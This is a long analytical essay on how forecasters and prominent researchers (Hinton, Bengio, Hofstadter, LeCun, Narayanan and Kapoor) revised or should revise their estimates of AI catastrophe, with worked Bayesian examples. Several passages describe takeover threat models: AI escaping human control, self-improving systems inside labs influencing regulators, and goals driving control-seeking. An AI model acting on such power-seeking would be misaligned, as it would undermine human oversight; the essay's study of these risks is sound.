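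Gleave now runs FAR.AI, a research organisation that works on AI safety. The listed topics of his later interview on the Future of Life Institute Podcast include the gradual loss of human influence and the training of less deceptive models. His interest in deception isn't evidence that he changed his mind, since he was already working on safety when he gave the hardest case a 10% chance. His website still describes the 2019 interview as giving his reasons for being "(cautiously) optimistic", but that refers to an old conversation. Neither source gives a newer figure to compare with the one from 2019, so although we can say which way his reasons should have moved his estimate, we can't tell whether it moved.

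### Was slow diffusion the main reason?

In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that they doubt AI will cause a catastrophe mainly because they think people can keep AI systems from doing serious harm even if the systems' goals are faulty. They call this control without alignment and don't think it is particularly hard. In their original essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argued that it doesn't require technical breakthroughs or drastic policies. Their best-known claim, that AI will spread slowly through the economy, was central to that essay. Readers may take it to be their main reason for doubting a catastrophe, but they say it mainly supports their economic forecast. They add that someone could coherently accept either argument without the other.

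If so, evidence that companies are adopting AI much faster than expected should greatly change their economic forecast and affect their view of safety less. Evidence that ordinary methods of control don't work should greatly change their view of safety and affect their economic forecast less.

However, the two arguments share some assumptions. One is that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, so institutions have many chances to intervene between an advance in the laboratory and its effects on society. This assumption implies that the economic effects will be slow. It also supports the safety case because, according to the original essay, an AI system would have to prove reliable at less critical work before people let it make important decisions. If people skip that stage, both arguments become weaker.

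The original essay pointed to areas such as criminal justice and insurance, where organisations mostly use simple statistical methods that are decades old. It also cited a sepsis-detection tool that did well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive users determine how fast AI spreads, and that individuals can and already do adopt chatbots without waiting for their institutions. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors said they had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

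Narayanan and Kapoor answered figures like this by noting that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The doctors' figure likewise counts people who have used the tool, however rarely, and a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan has not handed over the decision. So the doctors' figure is better evidence against slow adoption than against human control.

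A second objection weakens the safety case more than the first. AI companies face little regulation and are already skilled at using AI, so they can adopt new systems with almost no delay. If AI systems inside these companies start to improve their own successors, the critics say, they could become extremely capable before hospitals and courts have finished testing the previous generation. The companies could then use those systems to remove other obstacles, for example by influencing regulators. If the critics are right, slow diffusion through the rest of the economy would protect people much less.

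*AI is not normal technology* objects to a different step, arguing that Narayanan and Kapoor move too easily from the claim that AI's effects arrive gradually to the claim that AI is continuous with past technologies. A technology whose effects arrive slowly could still eventually become much harder to control than electricity was.

The other shared assumption is that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. The AI Futures Project answers that intelligence, like size, may be hard to compare in close cases, but large differences are still clear, just as a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a person. It also expects AI to begin repeatedly improving itself within two to ten years, which would make many current claims about AI's limits irrelevant.

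The second assumption, that AI can't greatly surpass people at the tasks that bring power, affects which news should count. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anybody more skeptical of their view, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. When people disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 warmed to their thesis, the two said that this was no reason to agree with them either. But some breakthroughs would undermine the second assumption. Narayanan and Kapoor predict, for instance, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If AI did either, both their economic forecast and their safety case would be weaker.

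In their November 2026 essay, Kapoor and colleagues still hold that human and organisational change will limit the pace more than AI's capabilities will. They accept fast capability gains, but the 2025 guide had already allowed for these, so this is not a retreat. They now give more attention to AI that automates AI research. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor considered this barely worth mentioning and thought the field was nowhere close to it. It is now one of the main subjects of their new research organisation, which will frequently test whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In the first tests, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

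The tone on policy also changed. The 2025 essay said that keeping control of AI did not require drastic intervention, while the 2026 essay calls for "dramatic institutional change". The two are compatible because the 2025 essay opposed interventions that assumed superintelligent AI would be hard to control, whereas the institutional reforms are meant to help society adapt. The 2025 essay also already recommended resilience against catastrophic risks. Given the reasons in that essay, fast capability gains alone did not require a large revision, and the 2026 essay does not make one.

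They reject numerical estimates of catastrophe, so we can't calculate how much any other evidence should move them. The original essay called catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks it discussed. The AI Futures Project objects that calling a risk speculative is no reason to give it low priority. Because they give no estimate, nobody can show that they failed to update one, but their predictions about forecasting and persuasion can still turn out to be wrong.

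Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly wrong, because their beliefs form a coherent whole. Suppose a reader who is willing to use numbers is 95% confident in their view, and puts the risk of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.2% if it is right and 15% if it is wrong. Her overall estimate is 0.9%. If evidence about adoption or control reduces her confidence to 80%, her estimate should rise to 3.2%, even though she still thinks they are probably right.

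## What happened to views that rested on human-level AI being far away?

In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Douglas Hofstadter said they had been wrong about how far away human-level AI was, and that AI now frightened them. Hinton and Bengio helped develop deep learning. Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book about minds and machines.

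All three sound like Ben, whose low estimate depended entirely on human-level AI being far off. To find out whether they were like him, we need to know whether they already had other reasons not to worry before 2023, and what else they changed their minds about at the same time.

| | Earlier expectation of human-level AI | When he stated it | Expectation in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | No sooner than 2070 | 2015 | 5 to 20 years |
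| Bengio | Decades to centuries | 2023, from memory | 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence |
| Hofstadter | Hundreds of years | 2023, from memory | Perhaps 5 years, perhaps 20 |

### Hinton's doubts about control

Hinton gave his date of 2070 to Nick Bostrom at a Royal Society conference. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) also reports that he expected political systems to use human-level AI "to terrorize people". When the reporter asked whether people could control an AI, he replied that less intelligent things did not have a good track record of controlling more intelligent ones. The one exception he gave was a baby controlling its mother, which he attributed to biological hardwiring. He said he continued his research because "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

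Eight years before he raised the alarm, Hinton already believed that people would probably be unable to control human-level AI. Taken literally, his date for human-level AI made the risk of an AI takeover by 2050 zero. He offered no other reason for thinking a takeover unlikely, so a single defeater, evidence that human-level AI could arrive sooner, would be enough to undermine his case for a low estimate. But he was hardly an optimist in 2015, when he described himself as "in the camp that is hopeless". His estimate with no deadline might have been high even then.

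Language models changed Hinton's mind about when human-level AI would arrive. *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023) describes how he answered an email from Fox News with the line "Fox News is an oxy moron", then asked ChatGPT to explain the joke. When he pointed out the space before "moron", he was astonished that it suggested he was comparing the channel to the addictive drug OxyContin. *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk*, which gathers his interviews from the spring of 2023, includes a puzzle he set GPT-4. Some rooms in his house are white, some blue and some yellow, and yellow paint fades to white within a year. He wants all the rooms to be white in two years, and GPT-4 told him to paint the blue ones yellow.

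He had also assumed that neural networks were a poor imitation of the brain, but by 2023 he thought they might learn better than brains do, because a large language model had about a trillion connections, against a brain's hundred trillion, yet contained perhaps a thousand times as much knowledge as a person has. Ten thousand copies of a model can also train on different data and then pool what they have learned, which people can't do. This is a reason to expect AI to go well beyond human level, whenever it gets there. He also now made the standard argument that almost any goal gives a system a reason to seek control.

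Hinton gave no numbers, so we use invented ones to compare the effect of the earlier date with that of the new arguments. Suppose that in 2015 he saw a 2% chance of human-level AI by 2043 and a 20% chance that it would take over if it came, which makes a 0.4% chance of takeover. Raising the first number to 70% would bring his estimate to 14%. If the new arguments also raised the second number to 30%, the estimate would reach 21%. The earlier date multiplies the estimate by 35 and the new arguments multiply it by 1.5, so most of the rise would come from the date even if he had also changed his mind substantially about the danger.

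In March 2023, Hinton would say only that it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. In December 2024, he told BBC radio that the chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years was 10–20%. We have no figure from before 2023, so we can't calculate how far his estimate moved.

His dates have changed little since then. In his 2024 Romanes Lecture, quoted by Analytics India Magazine, he gave a probability of 0.5 that AI would be smarter than people within 20 years. In an April 2025 interview he said 4 to 19 years, which means 2029 to 2044. His 2023 estimate of 5 to 20 years meant 2028 to 2043, so the range moved one year later, although PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades* calls the change a significant acceleration. In the same interview he also said that AI had developed faster than he expected and that there was a good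 chance of superintelligence within ten years, so he may now favour the early part of the range. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reports, he predicted that AI would outstrip the best mathematicians within a decade.

In 2015, he used the mother and baby as the exception that showed how hard AI would be to control. In 2025, he proposed that developers build "maternal instincts" into AI to achieve that control, according to Fox Business' *'Godfather of AI' warns machines could soon outthink humans*. If he came to trust this idea, his risk estimate could fall even if his dates for human-level AI stayed the same.

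### Bengio's reasons and their common assumption

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay from August 2023, Bengio gives several reasons why he used not to worry. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. The systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that it was hard to feel threatened by them. He also thought society would enjoy large benefits from AI long before any danger arrived. Finally, it was difficult to design safety mechanisms for human-level AI because it would probably work quite differently from current methods.

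All four of Bengio's reasons depend on the shared assumption that human-level AI is far away, and he had very little other support for his view. If human-level AI is near, the incompetence of today's systems is temporary, there will be few years of safe benefits, and the first dangerous systems may well resemble current ones. The fourth was only a reason to put off working on safety, not a reason to think that AI would be safe.

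Bengio's response to *Human Compatible* is the best evidence that his optimism rested largely on the danger being far away. He read a draft of the book in 2019, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that people could lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. Bengio says he understood the argument "intellectually" but still believed that AI research was on a good course and that the danger would matter only in the distant future. Four years later the same danger alarmed him, mostly because he expected it sooner.

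When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed by its command of language, and GPT-4 then showed clear progress at deliberate reasoning, which he had thought would need new ideas. As far as he could tell, its developers had mainly used more computing power and better data, without changing anything fundamental. He had also spent over two years on a method of his own that might close the remaining gap, but few people outside his laboratory could have revised their views because of it.

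His new forecast was 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence, so he gave at least a 90% chance of human-level AI within 20 years. If he would previously have put that chance at 10%, this change alone should have made his estimate of the risk from such AI over that period at least nine times as high. In July 2023 he told Australia's ABC that the chance of a catastrophic outcome was about 20%, but, as with Hinton, we have no earlier figure to compare it with.

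Bengio lost his only reason for discounting the danger, the belief that human-level AI was far away, and he also came to see the danger itself as worse. He took up Hinton's point about digital minds, noting that speech carries only about 39 bits a second, while computers can exchange what they have learned enormously faster. He began to worry that someone could cheaply retrain a harmless model for a malicious purpose, a route to disaster that may not require human-level AI. After reading more about AI safety, he concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (Bengio, 2023) summarises arguments, some of which would hold whenever human-level AI arrives, such as the point that even a small chance of an enormous disaster deserves attention.

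Bengio also attributes his earlier calm to researchers' desire to feel good about their work, and describes himself as "looking the other way" on catastrophic outcomes. If he is right, his estimate before 2023 may have been lower than his own reasons justified, and part of the later rise was a correction.

His later statements show that a risk estimate can come down again without a later date for human-level AI. In April 2025 he was still warning about catastrophe, in a talk titled *The Catastrophic Risks of AI — and a Safer Path*. That June he launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI which explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. In January 2026 he told Fortune that this work had made him much more optimistic, which gave him a new reason for hope that doesn't depend on human-level AI being decades away.

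### Hofstadter's changing titles

Hofstadter's wording is the closest to Ben's. In Amy Jo Kim's podcast episode *Doug Hofstadter*, recorded in 2023, he says he never doubted that machines could in principle rival human intelligence. But he had expected it to take hundreds of years, so he "wasn't worried about it". Then computers beat the best players at chess and Go, learned to translate, and began answering difficult questions in ordinary language. By 2023 he thought AI might eclipse humanity in five years or in twenty, and he called the prospect terrifying.

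He changed his view of the mind and did not adopt new arguments about how AI might seize power. It amazed him that anything deep could come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction, and he began to suspect that human thought was less complex than he had believed. His belief in that complexity had been his main reason for expecting a long wait, so he seems to have lost his calm because that one reason failed.

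Hofstadter's earlier comments are harder to interpret. Melanie Mitchell, his former doctoral student, writes in a 2019 book that he told a group of Google engineers in 2014 that he was "terrified". He was mostly afraid that AI would turn out to be easy, and that a few simple tricks would be enough to produce music like Chopin's. But he was also disturbed that machines might overtake people while his children were alive.

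In 2025 Hofstadter told the science writer John Horgan about an essay he had written in about 1993, "Who will be we, in 2493?", which asked whether the intelligent machines that might succeed us would count as "us". According to Horgan (2025), in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, he changed the year to 2093 a few years later, and was now wondering whether to change it to 2033. The first change suggests that the date he expected had begun to move in the 1990s, although a title isn't a forecast. If so, he lost his confidence in stages, and spoke about the loss most openly in 2023.

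Yet in *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, a 2022 essay for *The Economist*, he had called GPT-3 "cluelessly clueless" and put machine consciousness at least decades away. When asked how many parts the Andromeda galaxy would break into if someone dropped a grain of salt on it, GPT-3 had answered "an infinite number". Consciousness is a different milestone from human-level ability, and he asked readers not to hold him to the date. He kept some of his doubts afterwards, which is compatible with fearing what these systems may become. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quotes him warning that it is "a deep mistake" to treat such systems as perfectly reliable authorities.

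Hofstadter has given no probability, and it isn't clear which outcome he would assign one to. He told Kim that it was conceivable, but not clear, that AI would destroy humanity. He expected people to become as insignificant beside AI as cockroaches are beside people, but added that if this happened over hundreds of years, it "might be okay". For him, the speed of progress affects whether being overtaken counts as a catastrophe as well as how likely a catastrophe is, while for Ana and Ben it affects only the likelihood. Even a complete set of probabilities from him would therefore be hard to compare with theirs.

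### Stories told after the fact

Most of what we know about these earlier views comes from people looking back. In 1975 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth published a study of students who had estimated the chances of various outcomes before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened.

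Hinton may also have misremembered his old forecast as closer to his new one. In March 2023 he said that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, which would be 2043 to 2073. By May he remembered 30 to 50 years "or even longer". In 2015 he had told Bostrom that it would come no sooner than 2070, 27 years after the start of the March range. He may instead have shortened his forecast between 2015 and 2022. But memory can also err in the other direction, because a change of mind makes a better story when the old view was further from the new one. Hofstadter's "hundreds of years" fits the 1993 title of his essay much better than the title he gave it a few years later.

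Reporters also choose whom to write about, and they are more likely to cover a famous researcher who regrets his life's work than one who raises an estimate from 1% to 2%. Suppose that 200 researchers were calm mainly because human-level AI seemed far away, and that in 2023, 190 of them made modest revisions and ten became alarmed. A newspaper reader would hear about the ten and might conclude that anyone who stops believing human-level AI is far away becomes alarmed. The reported cases show that a view can depend on human-level AI being far away, but not how often it does.

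The three cases are not independent either. Bengio credits his argument about digital minds to a talk that Hinton gave in Cambridge in May 2023. Hofstadter brought up an interview in which Hinton said that part of him regretted his life's work. All three were also reacting to the same few language models. Someone who counts the cases as three independent pieces of evidence makes the error that Enke and Zimmermann found in their experiment.

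Hinton's case is the most useful because some of the evidence dates from before his views changed. His 2015 remark about control was close to a conditional forecast. Nobody recorded anything as clear from Bengio or Hofstadter.

### LeCun's two reasons

Yann LeCun won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Hinton and Bengio, but he did not share their alarm about AI. He has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at less than 0.01%, below the chance of an asteroid doing so.

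One of his reasons is that language models will not lead to human-level AI. They learn mainly from text, so in his view they have no proper model of the physical world and cannot plan. He also argues that small errors accumulate as a model produces one word after another, so long answers drift from the truth.

His other reason concerns motives. In a 2019 essay for *Scientific American*, "Don't Fear the Terminator", he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the urge to dominate comes from evolution rather than intelligence, and that animals needed it to survive and compete but machines don't. LeCun's 2022 paper, "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence", describes a system that predicts the consequences of its possible actions and chooses those that best meet its objectives. Engineers would fix some of these objectives permanently, and he has since proposed using them as guardrails.

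The progress of 2025 and 2026 bears almost entirely on the first reason. A long and correct mathematical proof is hard to reconcile with the claim that errors must accumulate, and finding one seems to require something like planning. LeCun usually answers that mathematics and programming are unusual subjects, because the reasoning consists of manipulating symbols and a computer can often check the result. He also notes that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that a cat understands the physical world better than a language model does. Proofs don't refute that answer. A household robot that ran on a language model and learned new chores as quickly as a person would be much stronger evidence against it. LeCun acted on his view in late 2025, when he left Meta to found a company that builds models of the physical world.

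In October 2024, though, he suggested that human-level AI might be about ten years off, through the kind of system he wants to build. That is well within the range that frightened Hinton and Bengio, so it would be a mistake to read his first reason as a belief that human-level AI is far away. His estimate of below 0.01% must therefore rest mostly on his views about motives and design.

Suppose LeCun became convinced that language models would reach human-level AI first. The argument about evolution would still hold, because language models aren't bred to fight for territory. Hinton's argument about control would also hold, since it doesn't require any urge to dominate. But LeCun's argument from design would be weaker, because it applies to systems with built-in objectives, and he has often complained that language models can't be controlled that way. Part of his second reason therefore depends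 on the first.

As a rough check, suppose he gives language models a 5% chance of reaching human level. His overall estimate can stay below 0.01% only if he puts the risk from such models below 0.2%. Raising the 5% to 50% would then increase his estimate tenfold, to about 0.1% at most, which would still leave him among the most optimistic people in the field. If he thought instead that human-level language models would carry a 5% risk, he would have needed to be at least 99.8% sure that nobody could build them, and moving to a 50% chance that somebody could would take his estimate to about 2.5%.

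## When is a small change reasonable, and when is it stubborn?

An optimist who hears that human-level AI is much closer than she thought may be right to keep almost the same risk estimate. Perhaps her estimate hardly depended on human-level AI being far off, or she had expected the news. Perhaps something reassuring happened in the same month, or the evidence was weaker than the headlines suggested. A stubborn person could give any of these explanations too, so each one needs a check that the optimist could fail.

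### Was the reason minor?

The best way to check whether a skeptic's small change is reasonable is to compare it with what she wrote down before the news. In the 2023 debate, the skeptics estimated the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 if AI solved a famous open math problem by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues counted any unsolved Millennium Prize problem, as long as prompting an AI system had produced the key pieces of the solution. The median skeptic said 0.12% if this happened and 0.10% if it didn't. If a skeptic with those views puts the risk at 0.12% after such a solution, her estimate matches the one she gave in advance.

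This record is not strong, because the researchers suggested spending only about ten minutes on the question. It is still better than an explanation she thinks of afterwards.

If she wrote nothing down, we can look at how she treated good news about the same reason. Suppose she says the pace of AI progress never mattered much to her estimate, but a few years ago she cut the estimate from 2% to 1% because a much-advertised model was disappointing. She needs to explain why news about the pace of progress halved her estimate then but barely changes it now.

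### Did she expect the news?

A person who was certain that something would happen has no reason to change her risk estimate when she learns that it has, but if she only thought it likely, she should change her estimate a little.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, imagines someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". She puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so her overall estimate should be 42% (80% of 50%, plus 20% of 10%). She can predict that she will probably become more worried, since there is an 80% chance that her estimate will rise by 8 points. But there is also a 20% chance that it will fall by 32 points, so the average expected change is zero. If she expected her estimate to rise on average, she should raise it now.

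So an event can multiply someone's estimate by at most one divided by the probability she gave that event. An event she thought 80% likely can multiply her estimate by at most 1.25. Her estimate should have at most a 50% chance of ever doubling, and at most a 10% chance of ever rising tenfold.

Carlsmith also gives an example, suggested by the researcher Katja Grace, that resembles the position of many optimists. You are in a boat, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill you, so your risk of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, you will see a sign one mile ahead. You will probably see no sign, and your estimate will then rise to 10%, even though you still expect to survive. If it rises to 50% instead, you must have learned something else or started too low. Similarly, someone who thinks human-level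 AI will probably arrive this century, and will probably be safe, should expect to become slightly more worried as it approaches.

To check whether an optimist expected the news, we need the probability she recorded beforehand. Superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, for example, can't say they expected it. We can't rely on memory, because many of the experts in a long study by Tetlock remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they had.

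The rule also applies before any news arrives. One skeptic in the 2023 debate had put the risk at one in 100 million. During a call, the skeptic guessed that events in the next seven years had about a 50% chance of changing the forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upward. The skeptic then thought "maybe that means my forecast is too low" and raised it tenfold, and later tenfold again, the second time "with frankly very little in the way of logic". The first increase was in the right direction, but to work out its size from the rule, the skeptic would have had to estimate how high the forecast was likely to go.

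The same check applies to people who are waiting for a particular kind of evidence. Suppose someone puts the risk below 0.1% because no leading scientific journal has published the case for it, but would put it above 1% if one did. If she thinks publication has a 10% chance of happening, her current estimate is too low, because a 10% chance of an estimate above 1% contributes more than 0.1% by itself.

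Carlsmith found a similar problem in his own estimate. His 2021 figures implied that he would put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at only about 8% if he saw the arrival of advanced AI systems capable of planning. But when he imagined facing machines that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant. He more than doubled his estimate soon afterwards. He isn't sure new evidence justified the increase, and thinks the old number may just have been wrong.

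Expecting to be more afraid later isn't always a reason to raise a risk estimate now. A person with a phobia of flying knows that she will think a crash more likely once she is on board, but she shouldn't raise her estimate today. Carlsmith generally trusts his later self about AI, because he will have seen more by then. An optimist may not trust her later self in the same way, but she should say so before she is frightened.

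### Did good news arrive at the same time?

Ana's estimate should have doubled from 1% to 2% when her confidence that human-level AI was far off fell from 60% to 20%. She could have stayed at 1% if her confidence in one of the other four safeguards had risen from 60% to 80%, or if her confidence in all four had risen to about 66%. Modest good news could therefore justify keeping her estimate at 1%, but she should be able to say what that news was.

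Three worried participants in the 2023 debate lowered their estimates because of the political response to GPT-4, one from 60% to 30%, another from 25% to 20%, and the third from 21% to 18%. The third had left regulation out of the original calculation, so that change was partly a correction. The same political response could also have held down an optimist's estimate while GPT-4 itself was pushing it up.

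One skeptic raised their risk estimate after a discussion of why AI systems might seek power, then lowered it because regulation seemed likely to restrict open-source research and slow AI down. The estimate started at 3% and ended at 2%. Someone who saw only those two numbers would not know that the skeptic had accepted an argument for greater risk.

Good news can offset the loss of a reason for optimism only if it would have lowered the optimist's estimate on its own. If Ana would have stayed at 1% after hearing only that governments were paying attention, she can't use their attention to cancel a doubling of her risk estimate. The news should also count for less if she already expected it. Ana was 60% confident from the start that governments would act in time, so seeing them do roughly what she expected should not reassure her much.

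Attention to AI should also lower a risk estimate less than action does. The worried participants gave a median risk of 18% if the US government adopted at least five of 12 proposed AI policies by the end of 2030, about 28% if it didn't, and a 36% chance that it would. If someone held all three views and then raised the 36% to 60%, her risk estimate would fall only from about 24% to 22%. Attention can even be a bad sign, because people might be worried about something that has already gone wrong. The same group's median risk was 25% if at least 15% of Americans named AI as the country's most important problem by 2030, and 20.5% if they didn't.

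### Was the evidence weak?

An optimist may think a result was less impressive than it seemed, perhaps because the test questions had leaked into the system's training data. She can make this claim precise by estimating how much more likely the result was if her reason for optimism is wrong than if it is right. If she says 1.2 times, her risk estimate should barely change. We can then ask how she would have treated a failure on the same test. If she would have cited it as proof that human-level AI was far off, the test was a good one by her own standards.

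Pessimists can break this rule too. In 2018 Carlsmith overheard someone worried about AI say that he would accept empirical arguments for concern, but only theoretical arguments for comfort. An optimist does the reverse if she treats every failure of an AI system as evidence and every success as a trick.

Weak evidence can also add up. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, argue that people don't recognise how strongly two weak signals of a rare event support it together. Suppose that one person in 100 has a disease, and that a positive test is ten times as likely in someone with the disease as in someone without it. After one positive test, the chance of disease is about 9%, so the patient is probably healthy. After a second, independent positive test, it is about 50%. Someone who dismissed each result because it left the disease unlikely would miss this,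 and so would someone who averaged the 9% that each test gives on its own.

An optimist who has called ten successive results weak should therefore multiply her ten likelihood ratios together to see their combined effect. Ten independent results with a ratio of 1.2 each would multiply her odds by about six. If the results have a common cause, as the tournament's four AI results partly did, the combined effect should be smaller.

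### Beliefs that outlast their support

All four explanations are sometimes true. But experiments show that people also keep beliefs after the support for them is gone, so we have reason to be suspicious of these explanations.

*Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports two experiments with a total of 60 schoolgirls and 144 female undergraduates. The participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and the experimenters told them they had done well or badly. The experimenters later explained that they had chosen these results at random beforehand. The participants understood this, but those who had received good results still rated their ability more highly than those who had received bad ones. In the second experiment, observers who watched both the test and the explanation also kept much of their first impression.

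This is very similar to what happens when a reason for optimism is undermined. The explanation gave a participant no information about her real ability, so she should have gone back to what she believed before the test. One likely cause of the error is that people think of their own reasons for a result. A student who hears that she is good at judging suicide notes may remember that her friends confide in her, and she still has that memory after the experimenter withdraws the result. Likewise, someone who reads in a study that AI can't plan may think of several reasons why it never will, and still believe them after the study turns out to be wrong.

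The new reasons might be good, so we can't tell her to simply discard them. But she can ask whether she would have found them convincing without the study. Knowing about the effect may also help her. When Ross and colleagues described it to participants as part of the explanation, the participants' mistaken impressions generally disappeared. Those impressions were about a minor skill and formed in a single session, so we can't infer from the experiments how strong the effect is for a belief about AI that someone has defended in public for ten years.

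### How far did experts move?

Tetlock's study of political and economic forecasts, which ran for almost 20 years, is closer to the case of AI. He asked experts how likely various outcomes were, and compared how much they later changed their minds with how much they should have under Bayes' theorem, given their own earlier probabilities.

For example, suppose an expert is 80% confident in her theory of a country's politics. She says that a coup has a 20% chance if her theory is right and a 60% chance if a rival theory is right. If a coup then happens, her odds in favor of her theory should fall from 4:1 to 4:3, which reduces her confidence to 57%. She can't object that this holds her to someone else's standard, because she supplied all the numbers.

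Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) divides experts into "foxes", who combine many small and sometimes conflicting ideas, and "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. When events surprised them, foxes changed their confidence by about 59% of the required amount and hedgehogs by about 19%. In some exercises, hedgehogs changed theirs in the wrong direction. In the example, the fox would end up about 66% confident in her theory and the hedgehog about 76%.

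An optimist with the superforecasters' median views of 2022 who should now move from 0.225% to 0.64% would reach 0.47% if she updated like a fox and 0.30% if she updated like a hedgehog. In either case, she could truthfully say that she had updated. The difference is also worrying because an estimate with a single defeater needs the largest revision when that defeater fails. Tetlock did not study the structure of people's estimates, but if hedgehogs are more likely to have a single defeater, they may make smaller revisions than foxes even when they need to make larger ones.

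Tetlock also catalogued the excuses experts gave when they were wrong. Some said the conditions for their forecast had never been met, or that an outside shock had interfered. Others said they had almost been right, or had only got the timing wrong. Some replied that politics is too unpredictable for one failure to matter, or that unlikely things sometimes happen. Others argued that they had made the better mistake, such as overestimating an enemy rather than underestimating one.

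Any of these excuses can be true. Forecasts with a 10% chance of being wrong should be wrong a tenth of the time. But the excuses are suspect because experts seldom applied them to their successes. An expert who says that an outside shock spoiled her forecast should be as willing to admit that another shock rescued an earlier one. An AI optimist who says that a mathematical breakthrough happened because mathematics suits AI unusually well should have said, before the breakthrough, that failure in mathematics would tell us little about AI in general.

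### Too much for weak evidence, too little for strong

People sometimes respond too much to evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025) start from the idea that people know which way evidence points but not how far it should move them, so they would treat most evidence as if it were of medium strength. The economists tested this in abstract experiments, a more naturalistic experiment, sports betting markets and financial markets. In each setting, people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence.

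Suppose an optimist who puts the risk at 1% treats evidence that should multiply her odds by 1.2 as if it should multiply them by 1.5, and evidence that should multiply them by 20 as if it should multiply them by only 6. The weak evidence raises her estimate to 1.5% instead of 1.2%, a barely noticeable difference, but the strong evidence raises it to 5.7% instead of 17%. She might react too much to every product launch and still react far too little when her main reason fails.

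The pattern may not always hold. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, a more recent working paper, attributes it to people overlooking one feature that determines how strong the evidence is, and argues that the pattern can disappear when they overlook several. News about AI has many such features, including how hard a test was, who ran it and how much help the system had. So we can't assume that every optimist who faces strong evidence has underreacted to it, and we still need to compare her revision with her own numbers.

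### Good forecasters usually move in small steps

An optimist could object that the best forecasters rarely make large revisions. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, in *Small steps to accuracy* (2020), studied 515 people who forecast geopolitical events in a four-year tournament with 481 questions. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes. The average person made two forecasts per question and changed their estimate by 20 percentage points at a time. People already designated superforecasters made about five forecasts per question and changed their estimates by 11 points at a time.

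The size of a forecaster's steps was a useful sign of skill, and smaller steps predicted lower error. The study measured error on a scale where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.5. The predicted score for an untrained forecaster with average habits, including steps of 20 points, was 0.36. With steps of 10 points it was 0.33, and with steps of 31 points it was 0.39.

But small revisions were mostly a sign that someone's first forecast was already good. People who made them had much more accurate first forecasts, and their advantage was smaller by the last forecast. How often people revised was unrelated to the accuracy of their first forecast, but was the best predictor of the accuracy of their last. An optimist whose original estimate depended on a mistake can't make it accurate with small revisions.

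Atanasov and colleagues also recalculated the final forecasts as if each forecaster had made larger or smaller changes. Making each change 20–30% larger would have reduced the average error by 0.3%. So on the whole, the forecasters changed their forecasts by about the right amount, if anything slightly too little.

The measure is also in percentage points, so a tenfold rise from 0.2% to 2% counts as only 1.8 points. Nearly every revision we might ask of an optimist is tiny by this standard, including many she would find painful.

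Half the questions in the tournament were open for 81 days or less, and most of those days probably brought little important news. An average over such days is a poor guide to the rare day when a main reason fails. For example, on the question of whether Bashar al-Assad would cease to be president of Syria by May 2020, a good forecaster might have moved between 5% and 10% for months, but if Assad had resigned, she should have gone straight to 100%. The failure of one reason for optimism about AI would rarely be so decisive, but how far she should move still depends on what she has just learned, not on how far she usually moves.

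The study also doesn't support leaving an estimate alone. Forecasters who more often re-entered their previous number tended to be less accurate. But revising often isn't enough if the estimate merely goes back and forth. A reader of Carlsmith's essay calculated that someone at 20% should give at most a 0.5% chance to her estimate rising to 30% and falling back ten times. A person whose estimate does this is probably responding to her mood, or to whichever arguments she happens to remember that day.

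### Writing the numbers down first

Most of these checks need a record from before the news, which an optimist can make in an afternoon. She should write down the outcome, the deadline, her estimate, her reasons, what persuaded her of each, and any assumption that several of them share. She should then choose a few events that could undermine the important reasons and estimate the risk with and without them, including some combinations, because two events together may be much more alarming than either alone.

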